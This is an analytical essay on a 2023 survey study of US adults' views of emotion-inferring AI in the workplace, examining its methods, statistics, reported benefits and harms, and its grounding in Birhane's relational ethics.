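# How US adults view emotion AI at work: the 2023 relational-ethics study by Corvite, Roemmich, Rosenberg and Andalibi

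## What the study asked, and whom

In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues asked 395 US adults what they would expect if an employer used software to infer their emotions. In this qualitative study, respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. Shanley Corvite and Kat Roemmich share first authorship, with Tillie Rosenberg and Nazanin Andalibi as co-authors, and all four worked at the University of Michigan. The paper came out in April 2023 and won a Best Paper Award, given to the top 1% of papers, at that year's CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers.

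The study's two research questions are how people expect emotion AI to affect them at work and how they think they would respond if an employer introduced it. The authors put these questions to "data subjects", meaning the people whose data such a system uses and whom its inferences may affect. They count everyone in the sample as a potential data subject, employed or not. They chose this group on the basis of relational ethics, Abeba Birhane's approach to judging an algorithmic system by starting from the needs and knowledge of the people it affects most.

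The paper also uses the term "emotional labor" throughout. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined it in 1983 for the effort of managing one's feelings, and how one shows them, to meet the demands of a job. A cashier who stays pleasant with a rude customer is doing emotional labor. If software scored pleasantness, the cashier would have to appear pleasant to the software as well as the customer.

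### Emotion AI, and whether it works

Emotion AI is software designed to infer emotions, moods or related inner states from data such as faces, voices, text or body signals. The insurer MetLife has used it in call centers for years. According to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*, the program analyzes the energy, pace and tone of agents' voices and shows a coffee cup on screen when an agent sounds tired.

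Vendors also promise employers higher productivity, fewer security and safety risks, more customer loyalty and sales, and healthier staff, according to *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), an interview study from the same month. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (Andalibi, 2024) reports that Andalibi and Karen Boyd found similar claims in patent applications for workplace emotion AI, along with claims that it could help employers decide whom to promote and whom to fire.

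Whether the software can do any of this depends partly on an old dispute in psychology. Corvite and colleagues write that most systems sort expressions into categories that go back to Paul Ekman, who held that people in every culture express six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on faces and emotion and concluded that the link is much weaker. Barrett says in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary by the review's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not. She later gave a figure of about 35% in Scientific American. At either rate, a program that equates scowling with anger will miss most anger and also flag people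 who are only concentrating.

Later studies have found that facial movements carry some information about emotion, but not much. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, a 2021 study, used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. *More than just smiling* (2026) found facial movements that distinguish among 22 positive emotions, but its authors call the effects small. Cheek raising, for example, was 28% more likely for amusement than across the whole set. The authors expect larger differences between positive and negative emotions.

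All of this evidence concerns faces, so systems that analyze voice or text need separate tests. Roemmich and colleagues cite a study in which leading emotion metrics did not match what workers reported feeling. Corvite and colleagues cite evidence of bias from Lauren Rhue, who found that facial emotion recognition assigned more negative emotions to Black faces, however much the person smiled.

### How many employers use it

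Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry forecast that 50% of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor their employees' mental wellbeing by 2024. Their source is a 2021 note from the research and advisory firm Gartner, with "Maverick* Research" in its title. The forecast does not establish how many employers actually used emotion AI this way.

In March 2024 Andalibi gave a similar number for current use, writing that over 50% of large US employers use emotion AI to infer employees' internal states. The accompanying link goes to a different Gartner piece, *The Future of Employee Monitoring*, and Gartner's survey on that subject measured something broader. According to Entrepreneur's *How Companies Use Tech to Track Workers*, Gartner surveyed 239 large corporations about "nontraditional monitoring techniques" and found that use rose from 30% in 2015 to 50% in 2018. ASE's *The Explosion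 of Employee Monitoring Technology* reports the same survey as "more than 50%", which is close to Andalibi's wording. SHRM's *Watching the Workers* gives 46% for 2018, citing Gartner's Brian Kropp, and its examples of such monitoring are analyzing email text, logging computer usage and tracking employees' movements. Some of those companies may have been inferring emotions, but a company that only logged computer use would also have counted. If this survey is the source, the claim about emotion AI does not follow from it, and the data predate the pandemic, when Andalibi says the practice grew.

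A measured rate of emotion AI use for 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. Turner (2022), in *The Right Way to Monitor Your Employee Productivity*, cites Gartner research showing that the number of large employers using tools to track their workers had doubled since the pandemic began, but this again includes tracking of any kind. In August 2024 Gartner placed emotion AI for sales teams at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", the stage of its hype cycle where enthusiasm runs furthest ahead of results. That placement fits poorly with the claim that half of employers would have emotion AI by then, although sales is only one use of it.

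Coverage from 2026 describes products and pilots but doesn't give rates of use. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* mentions a Burger King pilot of a headset chatbot that rates employees' friendliness, and office chairs with sensors for heart rate and breathing. Market estimates don't help either, because they differ so widely. Tech Brew reports a forecast that the global market could triple to $9 billion by 2030, while Corvite and colleagues cited a market of about $23 billion in 2022. The two estimates almost certainly measure different things. Emotion AI seems to be on sale and in use at some large employers, but these sources don't support putting a percentage on its use.

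### How the researchers ran the survey

The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online platform that screens its survey respondents in advance. They began with 300 people, using a Prolific feature that matches a sample to the US population by age, sex and race or ethnicity. Such a sample contains few members of some groups that emotion AI may be especially likely to harm, so the researchers recruited another 455 people from three of these groups: people of color, gender minorities, and people with mental illness. They randomly selected 109 of the 455 to add to the sample. After they removed 14 responses that were blank, disingenuous or duplicates, 395 people remained, 289 from the representative sample and 106 of those added later.

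The researchers recruited 37 of the 106 for mental health, 34 for gender and 35 for race or ethnicity. They had stopped seeing new themes in the group's answers, so they did not enlarge it. This is a sensible rule for finding out what kinds of things people say, but a poor basis for estimating how many people say them. The authors state that statistical results were not their goal in analyzing the oversample, but they report percentages throughout, as shares of the combined 395. Since they picked more than a quarter of those people for belonging to particular groups, the percentages are not estimates for US adults.

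Before writing anything, each respondent read 28 vignettes, short descriptions of uses of emotion AI, in random order. Each of 14 purposes appeared twice, once with records of what employees say or type and how they say it, and once with images or video of their faces. In a typical vignette, respondents rated their comfort "with your employer using a computer program to automatically detect your emotional states" for the purpose of "diagnosing mental illness in employees earlier than otherwise possible". Emotional states, as defined at the top of the survey, included stress, depression, fatigue and attentiveness as well as happiness and anger. The paper does not cover the comfort ratings.

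Eleven of the 14 purposes concern health, wellbeing or support, such as diagnosing dementia or ADHD early, planning mental health resources, running a therapy chatbot, and alerting the employer when someone may need help. The other three are inferring whether employees might harm others, assessing individual performance, and avoiding the subjectivity of surveys or a manager's impressions. None of the 14 closely matches a system like MetLife's, which coaches people on how they sound to customers.

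After the vignettes, respondents answered three open-ended questions, and the paper's findings come from those answers. The questions covered the benefits, if any, that respondents associated with emotion AI in the workplace, the risks or concerns they associated with it, and the aspects of their identity that might have shaped their comfort with it. The survey also covered healthcare, and a separate paper, *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (2024), reports those answers. Respondents again expressed both hopes, such as better diagnosis, and fears, such as losing their own voice in treatment.

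### How they coded the answers

Five coders first read the answers of 50 randomly chosen respondents, independently labeling whatever seemed relevant. Andalibi grouped their labels into a codebook. Three of the five tried it on another 35 responses and revised it. Two coders then separately applied the final version to 20 new responses so the team could measure how closely they agreed.

The authors measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the coders' actual disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The authors wanted a score above 0.75 and, after two rounds, reported 0.85 for concerns and 0.735 for benefits, with an average of 0.7925.

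The average score meets the threshold, but the score for the benefits theme falls just short. With only 20 responses in a round, a couple of different coding decisions could have moved the score either way. Still, the paper's best-known finding, that roughly one third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves, presumably depends on the benefits coding. After the test, the two coders divided the remaining responses between them, so most answers had only one initial coder. No new codes came up in that round, and the whole team met afterwards to refine the themes.

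### What the design can support

The vignettes listed many possible benefits and no risks. The authors acknowledge that this framing may have made answers more positive. They also think some respondents may have found the vignettes controversial and reacted against them, which would have made answers more negative. In defense of the design, they point out that the open questions let people bring up whatever they liked and that the demographic questions came last.

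The survey's framing matters more for some findings than for others. A respondent who names early diagnosis as a benefit may only be repeating what the survey had just proposed, so the list of benefits is weak evidence of what people would come up with unprompted. Positive framing is a less likely explanation when a respondent sees no benefit even after 28 suggestions. Its effect on the concerns is somewhere in between. A question about an employer using video of one's face to assess one's performance can make a reader think of risk without mentioning it, so the authors seem too generous when they say that the vignettes implied no harms and therefore could not have primed people to think of any.

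The survey also did not directly address the second research question, since none of its three open questions asked people how they would respond to emotion AI. The paper's findings about hiding one's feelings or quitting come from respondents who mentioned these reactions unprompted, so the reported shares are probably well below what a direct question would have produced.

Respondents were also answering about imagined situations. A common objection to such answers is that people do not behave as they say they will. The authors reply that there is evidence that they often do, and that the study was in any case about attitudes, for which behavior is irrelevant. This reply works for the first research question but less well for the second, which is about conduct. The authors acknowledge in their findings that it is difficult to know whether people would act as they predicted.

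Respondents could choose more than one employment status. Of them, 176 worked full time, 61 worked part time, 47 were looking for work and 100 were outside the paid workforce, a category covering retirees, full-time students and caregivers. At most 60% had a job, so Andalibi uses the word loosely when calling respondents "workers" in the 2024 article. The researchers did not ask about industry or occupation, so nobody can tell from these data whether call center agents, who may already be subject to the technology, see it differently from accountants.

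The demographic table also appears to have a misprint. It lists 364 men and 202 women in a sample of 395. People could choose several genders, but at least 171 of them would have had to choose both "man" and "woman" for those counts to be right. A count of 164 men would fit. The findings don't depend on this number, but comparing men's and women's answers would require the correct one.

Corvite and colleagues do not claim that their findings represent workers as a whole, and they warn against applying them to schools, hospitals or policing, where people have different expectations about who may know what they feel. They recommend larger surveys of particular groups of workers, including people who know that their employer already uses emotion AI on them.

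## The benefits and harms people named

The survey asked respondents, "In what ways, if any, do you think these systems could benefit you?" About 32% answered that they saw no benefit. Some wrote only "None", while others gave reasons. P103 (the paper identifies respondents by number) thought that "computers and such have not advanced enough to take the place of people", a view that better software might change. P86, who has a mental health condition, objected to "the intrusion of employers into employees' personal health", which better software would not address.

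The question was about benefits to the respondent personally, so a retiree could answer "none" without having any view on whether the software would help people with jobs. Corvite and colleagues describe respondents who named no benefits both as people who "did not foresee any benefits" and as people who "did not note any benefit". The second description would better fit someone who wrote only about risks.

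Corvite and colleagues sort the benefits people hoped for and the harms they feared into three areas: wellbeing, work and employment, and the fairness of employers' judgments. Many respondents named both benefits and harms.

### Wellbeing

The most common hope, which 30.6% of respondents mentioned, was that emotion AI would make employers or workers more aware of health problems and lead to support. Another 15.9% mentioned catching a health condition early. P57, who has a mental health condition, imagined a system noticing "an OCD relapse before I do", leaving time to act on it.

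P57 began that answer with "Used responsibly". P3, a non-binary person with a mental health condition, expected to benefit "if employers are fair and understanding of their worker's mental health". These respondents expected benefits only if the employer behaved well or the system worked fairly. Corvite and colleagues treat such conditions as typical of the wellbeing answers, but they don't count how many people attached one. P230, who takes medication for a mental health condition, set no condition and wrote that the systems "would 100% benefit me".

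Loss of privacy concerned 50.9% of respondents, making it the most common theme in the study. Some expected the monitoring itself to harm them. P363, who has several health conditions, wrote that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

One in five respondents thought workers' emotions were none of the employer's business. "It's an employee's responsibility to seek out help", wrote P56, a white woman who worked full time. The authors connect this view to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. A worker might, for example, tell a doctor about their depression but object to a manager learning of it.

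Only 5% mentioned misdiagnosis. P36 was afraid of ending up in a psychiatric ward "just because a computer thought you needed it". The 5% figure understates the worry about errors because the authors count most of it as a fairness problem.

### Work and employment

Of the respondents, 15.4% thought emotion AI could improve how employers manage performance. Several of them were thinking of workload. P148, a Black man who worked full time, thought the system could alert his employers when he was "overrun with work and burnt out". Another 10.9% mentioned safety, usually the chance to spot a colleague who might hurt someone.

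Twice as many people, 33.4%, feared that employers would use the inferences to make unjust decisions, such as firing people or denying them raises and promotions. P50, who has multiple health conditions, thought employers might force workers with mental health problems into unpaid leave. Some people, 19.7%, feared that the technology would add to the power employers already have. P44 doubted that workers could refuse it: "Any 'consent' on employees is largely illusory in this context." A smaller group, 8.1%, expected to work worse under observation, for example because they would be embarrassed if a manager called them out.

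One participant, P245, held both views. She hoped the system would push her employer to offer support she needed. She also had a felony conviction from years ago and feared that a safety system would block people like her "by accidentally saying they're dangerous".

### Bias and stigma

Few people expected emotion AI to make employers fairer. Only 3% mentioned less bias, and 5% thought it might reduce the stigma of mental illness, mainly because they wouldn't have to disclose their illness in a conversation. P180's hope for less bias was also conditional, "assuming the software adjusts for those differences", meaning differences between people of different identities. A developer could in principle meet this condition by building software that is equally accurate across groups, but only an employer can meet P3's.

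Respondents expressed fears much more often than they named benefits. More than a third (36%) worried that the software would misread their emotions and that employers would believe it. P94, a Hispanic or Latino man who worked full time, imagined an employer thinking someone was suicidal "because a system saw them make a weird facial expression". Discrimination came up in 15.9% of answers. P7, who is transgender and non-binary, asked "Who is deciding what expressions 'look violent'".

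Another 2.3% expected more stigma around mental health, and some of them worried that the technology would be accurate. P234, a Black woman with several mental health conditions, feared that an employer would learn about them and discriminate against her even though the law forbids it, and wrote, "I can't afford to take that chance."

### Conforming, distrusting and refusing

The authors classify 7.6% of respondents as conforming, which means they would change how they act or feel at work to suit the software. P185 would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software" to keep her employer from knowing her mental state. P71, who is disabled, expected to "exert a massive amount of energy masking", which means behaving in ways that look normal to other people but don't come naturally. They would do this even when alone in their office, and they thought it would leave them distracted and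 unproductive.

Another 4.1% said they distrusted the technology, and 3.5% said they would refuse it by quitting, turning down a job or withholding consent. P292, who worked part time, would take its use as a sign that "it is time to find a new employer". P124 vowed never to work for an organization that used such systems, but is retired and has no job to lose. Corvite and colleagues acknowledge that many workers are not in a position to refuse.

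### What the percentages count

The paper gives these results as percentages, without head counts. For 395 respondents, the percentages work out to about 127 people who saw no benefit, 201 who raised privacy concerns, 30 who expected to conform and 14 who would refuse.

These figures count people who mentioned something in answer to an open question, so they don't measure how many people hold a view. For example, 3% mentioned less bias, but the other 97% may or may not have agreed with them. This matters most for conforming and refusing, because the researchers never asked people what they would do.

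How often people named each benefit may also partly reflect which benefits the vignettes suggested. The vignettes often concerned support, which was the benefit people named most. Only one of the 14 purposes concerned avoiding human subjectivity, and few people named less bias as a benefit.

The open questions leaned toward harms, with two prompts for concerns and one for benefits. Corvite and colleagues describe three open questions, but Roemmich's 2025 dissertation, *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, lists four, which asked about benefits, harms, "other concerns", and the respondent's identity. Corvite and colleagues conclude that the risks "overshadowed" the benefits. That may well be right, but the greater number and variety of concerns is weaker evidence for it because people had an extra prompt to name them.

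### Were marginalized people more skeptical?

For each theme, Corvite and colleagues also report the share of people who raised it that had a marginalized identity. They define this as being a person of color, a gender minority, or someone with present or past mental illness. Of the 127 people who saw no benefit, 91 (71.7%) had a marginalized identity.

The 71.7% figure doesn't show that marginalized people were especially skeptical, because the paper doesn't give their share of the whole sample. If they also made up 71.7% of all respondents, they were exactly as likely as everyone else to see no benefit.

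A second analysis of the same survey, Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, allows a rough estimate of the share of participants who were marginalized. It describes the representative sample of 300 people before the survey study dropped 11 of them. That sample included 103 people not classed as white, 117 with present or past mental illness, and 6 who were trans or non-binary. The overlap between these groups is unknown, so the marginalized share of the sample could be anywhere from 39%, if they overlap completely, to 75%, if they don't overlap at all. Everyone in the oversample counts as marginalized by design, so the share for all 395 participants is between about 55% and 82%. If the three characteristics were independent, it would be about 71%.

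That is almost the same as 71.7%, so it gives no good reason to think marginalized people were more skeptical. The range is too wide, though, to prove the two groups were equally skeptical.

Marginalized people made up 82.6% of those who mentioned support and 71.7% of those who saw no benefit, a comparison that doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. Among marginalized respondents, 100 mentioned support and 91 saw no benefit. Among the other respondents, 21 mentioned support and 36 saw no benefit. Some of this gap could be chance, but it suggests that marginalized respondents were, if anything, more hopeful about support than the rest, although the 71.7% alone gives a different impression.

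A few paragraphs after defining marginalized identities, Corvite and colleagues add women to the list but repeat the same 71.7%. That figure can be correct under both definitions only if none of the other 36 people who saw no benefit was a woman, which is unlikely. If the researchers did count women, marginalized people made up about 86% of the whole sample by the same rough method, and so would be under-represented among those who saw no benefit.

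Finally, the figure for privacy is almost certainly a mistake. The authors report that 36.7% of the people who raised privacy had a marginalized identity, about half the share for most other themes. Taken at face value, privacy would be mainly a concern of people who are not marginalized. But no whole number of people out of 201 comes to 36.7%. The figure does match 145 out of 395, so the authors probably divided by the whole sample by accident. Dividing 145 by 201 gives 72%, in line with the other themes. (Two smaller themes have shares that don't correspond to whole numbers of people either, but much less depends on them.)

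### What the comfort ratings add

Respondents' comfort ratings for each vignette avoid some of the problems with open answers. Everyone rated every purpose, so the results don't depend on what came to mind. Roemmich and Andalibi analyze the ratings from the representative sample and from a separate sample of 385 people recruited from the same three groups, which they call minoritized.

Mean comfort with emotion AI at work was 32.5 in the representative sample and 32.6 in the minoritized one, on a scale from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). For healthcare it was about 50 in both. The workplace ratings were low even though respondents were told to assume that they had consented to the monitoring and that their employer would not share the information unless a vignette said otherwise. The ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 points, as large as the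 mean, so many must have been close to zero and a good number well above the middle of the scale.

Roemmich and Andalibi don't report the average rating for each purpose. They report how far each purpose moved comfort up or down from a baseline, which was giving employers data about employees' wellbeing. Because everyone rated every purpose, combining these effects with the overall mean gives approximate averages:

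| Purpose of the monitoring | Representative sample | Minoritized sample |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring whether employees might harm others | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| Sharing data with academic researchers | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| Inferring whether employees might harm themselves | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| Inferring mental health for groups only | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Planning mental health resources | 33.4 | 35.7 |
| Giving employers data about wellbeing | 31.2 | 31.9 |
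| Assessing work performance | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| Diagnosing mental illness early | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| Inferring each individual's mental health | 27.8 | 28.2 |

No purpose got a comfort rating as high as 40, and the highest and lowest ratings were only about ten points apart. People were about six points more comfortable with an employer inferring the mental health of a group than that of each individual, which fits the open answers about privacy. The ratings fit less well with the benefits people named. Only 10.9% of respondents named safety, yet preventing harm to others got the highest rating. More people named early diagnosis, but its rating was among the lowest, so people can evidently see a benefit in something and still not want their employer to do it.

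Trust in employers made a large difference. In the representative sample, people who scored ten points higher on trusting employers with sensitive information were about five points more comfortable with emotion AI. In the minoritized sample, they were four points more comfortable. General concern about online privacy had no detectable effect. This pattern seems to match P3's condition, in that people who expect employers to behave well mind the technology less. However, the trust questions came after the vignettes, so the vignettes may have influenced the answers.

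Respondents were also slightly more comfortable with analysis of speech and text than of faces, by 2.7 points in the representative sample and 4.3 in the minoritized one. Roemmich and Andalibi state the opposite in their introduction, but that is probably a mistake, because their regression tables match their discussion of the results. The manuscript is still a draft, and its demographic table for the minoritized sample adds up to at least 413 people instead of 385. According to its cover page, it is under revision for the journal *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. No journal version seems to have appeared, although Roemmich includes the analysis in her dissertation.

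The same page states that marginalized participants "consistently reported heightened privacy concerns compared to the general population". The workplace averages for the two samples are practically identical, so they don't show this. The claim seems to rest on predicted ratings, which are lower in the minoritized sample. But the starting point for those predictions is a white man with a degree and no mental illness, who is a poor guide to what marginalized people think. The difference between the two samples' starting points is also well within the margin of error. At least 39% of the representative sample belongs to one of the three groups, so the samples are less distinct than their names suggest.

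In the minoritized sample, Black respondents were about 7 points more comfortable than white respondents with emotion AI at work, and Asian respondents were about 8 points less comfortable. Both differences ran in the same direction in the representative sample, but the evidence was weaker. In the representative sample, people in treatment for a mental illness were about 6 points more comfortable than people without a mental illness, but the minoritized sample showed no difference. Roemmich and Andalibi suggest that Black respondents may underestimate the risks or see greater benefits, but the ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

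A later survey found a similar pattern by race. Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the US about emotion AI in 11 contexts, including work, and presented the results in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in every context and highest in healthcare. People of color were generally more comfortable than white people, with exceptions such as job interviews and public spaces. Yet the article also lists "minorities" among the groups with significantly lower comfort. Both statements could be true if the second refers to other minorities, such as gender minorities. In that case, the single marginalized category that Corvite and colleagues use would combine groups that are more comfortable than the majority with groups that are less comfortable.

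## Relational ethics and the case against a technical fix

Corvite and colleagues conclude that emotion AI is "a poor and dangerous solution" to problems at work, and that some of its harms would remain even if the software became accurate and unbiased. They draw on relational ethics, which the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane set out in *Algorithmic injustice* (2021).

### What Birhane argues

Birhane objects to a habit of thought she calls rationality, which she traces back through Newton and Descartes to Plato. People with this habit trust abstract reasoning more than experience, and they treat the person doing the reasoning as a neutral observer who could be anyone. She thinks data science has inherited it. A data scientist decides what to measure, strips out context while cleaning the data, and treats the result as a neutral picture of the world. Birhane says the observer is usually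 a privileged Western white man, and the picture reflects his concerns.

Birhane thinks the same habit turns injustice into an engineering problem. If a system treats one group worse than another, engineers look for the fault in the dataset and correct it. She objects that this assumes a single correct description of the world, when ideas of fairness change over time and differ between societies. Even a corrected tool may do harm, because people can use it to punish or spy on others. She would rather ask what the tool is for, who benefits and who gets hurt.

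Birhane accepts that technical work can be part of the remedy. In *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, Birhane and Cummins call technical solutions necessary but warn that they can hide bias without removing it.

Her alternative is "relationality", the view that people become who they are, and come to know things, through their relations with others. She draws on the African philosophy of ubuntu, on cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together, and on Black feminist thought. She adopts Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between knowledge, which people can get from books, and wisdom, which comes from living through something. Collins trusts wisdom more on matters of oppression.

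This is why relational ethics starts from the people an algorithm affects most. Marginalized groups suffer more of the harm. Birhane gives the example of pedestrian-detection software, which makes more errors with dark-skinned people. She also credits these groups with epistemic privilege, meaning their experience makes them better than others at recognizing harm. People with more power can easily overlook an injustice that doesn't affect them.

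### What the survey study takes from Birhane

Relational ethics led the researchers to survey the people whose emotions the software would infer, rather than vendors, managers or AI experts. For the same reason, they oversampled marginalized groups, whose views a representative sample might have obscured. Relational ethics also affects how they interpret the answers, as they call respondents "privileged knowers" who are best suited to identify a technology's harms.

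Attributing epistemic privilege to all the respondents stretches Birhane's idea, since she attributes it to "minoritized populations". Corvite and colleagues quote her words but apply them to data subjects in general, who in this sample include white men with full-time jobs. The extension has some merit, because almost any employee has less power than their employer and knows what it is like to depend on one.

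But Birhane bases the privilege on lived experience, and the study doesn't establish that respondents had any experience of emotion AI. They know about employers, illness and discrimination. When P71 predicted that masking would be exhausting, P71 already knew how much effort masking takes. A respondent's guess about how often the software would misread faces is based on much less experience. Birhane also notes that algorithmic harms may be "invisible to designers and communities alike".

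### St. Johns's reply

Mimi St. Johns argues in *Against Relationality* (2023) that "lived experience" is itself a Western idea, which goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. St. Johns adds that the idea has served reactionaries as well as progressives, and that lived experience can't replace moral norms or statistics.

The reply's point about origins is its weakest, because where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is right, and Birhane openly uses Western sources. The rest of the reply is harder to answer. People's experiences conflict, and experience alone can't determine whose should prevail or show how common a harm is. As St. Johns points out, nobody could show that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications without statistics.

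The survey contains a conflict of this kind. P391 wanted to know if a coworker might hurt someone, while P245, who has a felony conviction, feared that a system built to find such people would label her dangerous. Relational ethics might favor P245 as the more vulnerable, but someone with a violent coworker is vulnerable too. To decide between them, an employer or lawmaker would need a principle, such as that nobody should lose a job over an unproven prediction, and would need to know how often the system is wrong. Similarly, a worker may suspect that software is biased against her, but Rhue's measurements were needed to show that it assigned more negative emotions to Black faces in general.

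Birhane has a partial answer. She says her approach is "not a call to relativism", and she relies on statistical studies herself to show that marginalized people suffer more. But she doesn't explain how to settle a disagreement between two people who both speak from experience. If St. Johns is right, the survey can show researchers which harms to look for, but they need other evidence to find out how often those harms occur.

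### Should the benefits count as much as the harms?

Corvite and colleagues warn that readers could use the benefits respondents named "to legitimize using [emotion AI] in the workplace," and say this is not the study's goal. They give no similar warning about the harms. They also write that data subjects "do not fall trap to the allure" of emotion AI, a strange description of a sample that includes P230, who has bipolar depression and was sure the systems would help. If P230 is a privileged knower, it isn't clear why P230's hope of benefiting should count for less than another respondent's fear of harm.

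Relational ethics is supposed to put people's "needs and welfare" at the center, so it can't easily set aside what marginalized people say they need. Birhane says they are better at recognizing harm and makes no such claim about benefits, so one could give less weight to the benefits they report. But she bases her claim on their lived experience, and someone who lives with bipolar depression knows about missing support as well as stigma.

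The survey's design provides a better defense. Respondents had just read vignettes that suggested the benefits and listed no harms. Some expected to benefit only if their employer behaved well, so their hopes don't give other employers permission to use emotion AI. P230's enthusiasm also doesn't entitle an employer to monitor P86, who objects, though that follows from consent and doesn't require relational ethics. Corvite and colleagues mostly read the hopes as evidence of what workers lack, such as mental health support, which seems sensible.

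But the fears can be read the same way, because they too were mostly about what employers might do. A respondent who expects to be fired over an inferred mood is telling us at least as much about their trust in employers as about the software. The survey's design is a good reason to give less weight to how often people named benefits, but it doesn't justify treating the fears as knowledge about the technology and the hopes only as signs of unmet need.

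Data on race make the asymmetry harder to defend. Black respondents to the same survey were more comfortable with emotion AI at work than white respondents were, and Roemmich and Andalibi, two of the study's authors, suggested elsewhere that these Black respondents may underestimate the risks. That may be true, but it is an awkward suggestion from researchers who hold that marginalized people are the best judges of harm. The later survey that UMSI News describes fits the theory slightly better. In job interviews, where people of color have good reason to expect discrimination, they were not more comfortable with emotion AI than white people were.

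### Would better software solve the problem?

The study's main argument runs roughly as follows, though Corvite and colleagues don't number the steps:

1. Technology amplifies the intentions and abilities that employers already have.
2. Employers often lack the will or the ability to protect wellbeing and treat people fairly.
3. Privacy loss, pressure to conform and employers' power over workers don't depend on the software making mistakes, and greater accuracy could make some of these worse.
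4. Workers can avoid the harm only by conforming, which costs them effort and health, or by refusing, which many can't afford.
5. It is therefore doubtful that employers can defend using emotion AI at all.

Kentaro Toyama's idea of amplification is that technology multiplies what people are already able and inclined to do. An employer could use emotion AI to find exhausted staff sooner, whether to help them or to get rid of them. The idea fits the conditions that respondents set, but the survey can't test it because it didn't study any employers. Taken alone, the idea doesn't count for or against emotion AI, since it also implies that good employers would do more good. It may also be incomplete, because a manager who has never thought about anyone's mood may start to act on moods once a dashboard scores them.

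Much depends on employers' intentions, and the evidence about them comes from outside this study. Corvite and colleagues cite work that describes corporations as "heedless of the well-being" of their employees, which is too sweeping. *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews suggesting that progressive companies often valued employees' health mainly as a means to profit. Such a company will still protect health when doing so is profitable.

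The difficulty arises when protecting workers' health isn't profitable. A participant in Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues' *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023) once had to install software with reminders to look away from the screen, but could not imagine an employer urging a stressed worker to take more vacation. The case against a technical fix needs only the weaker claim that workers can't rely on employers when health and profit conflict. That claim seems plausible, and many of the survey's respondents believe something like it.

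The strongest part of the argument is that emotion AI can do harm even when it is accurate, which is close to Birhane's point that an unbiased tool can still do harm. This claim needs little support from the survey. If software correctly infers that someone is depressed, the employer learns something private that a wrong guess would not have revealed. P328 noted that a correct reading could also make her aware of her feelings at a bad moment.

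The effect of better accuracy on conforming is less clear. Software that correctly read P71's natural expressions would give P71 less reason to mask. But people who wanted to hide real distress would have to try harder, because a fake smile might no longer work. Better accuracy would also remove a good deal of harm, since misreading was one of the most common fears. Corvite and colleagues are right that some harms would persist, but we can't tell from this whether they would outweigh the benefits of software that worked.

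**Conforming or refusing.** Corvite and colleagues cite research that links emotional labor to burnout, stress and lower job satisfaction. They expect emotion AI to add the most burden for people who already do more emotional labor, including service workers, women, autistic people and racial minorities. The survey's own evidence is that a few dozen people brought up conforming or refusing without being asked.

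In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an article for the magazine Interactions, Andalibi summarizes interviews with 14 job seekers who had experienced emotion AI in job interviews. They too worried about having to show emotions in ways that felt unnatural. Still, workers have alternatives to conforming or quitting, such as bargaining as a group or pressing for a change in the law.

The conclusion that no use of emotion AI at work is defensible also requires comparing the software with managers' own judgment, which the study doesn't do. Managers already guess at what their staff feel, often badly, and a few respondents hoped that software would be less prejudiced. To support the conclusion, one would have to show that emotion AI is worse than managers' guesses, or that employers shouldn't use either.

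### Consent and control

An employer could answer much of this argument with safeguards, such as seeing only department-wide averages, making participation voluntary, or letting workers keep their results private.

Chowdhary and colleagues presented a scenario with two of these features to 15 people in six small sessions. It involved Amellio, a fictional app that collects data from a worker's computer and a wearable sensor and gives the worker insights about their wellbeing. Managers encourage workers to use the app but don't require it. The researchers asked what it would take for consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific, a standard that Planned Parenthood developed for sexual consent.

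Many participants doubted that Amellio could meet it. Workers depend on their employer for their income and, in the US, often for health insurance, so an invitation from a manager can feel like an instruction. Objecting also carries risks. One participant did not want to explain their concerns to a manager because that would reveal that they were autistic. Others pointed out that workers can't check what else an employer does with data from a company device.

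Participants proposed an opt-in system with no penalty for declining, oversight by an outside body, and a rule that managers must not know who has signed up. One argued that even anonymous, grouped data would not protect privacy well enough. Comfort ratings in the survey study were only slightly higher for reporting on groups.

Most of the 15 participants worked in technology, and many had expertise in privacy or AI, so they may have been warier than most people. They were probably also better able to refuse than a warehouse worker would be. Chowdhary and colleagues leave open whether meaningful consent to such technology is possible.

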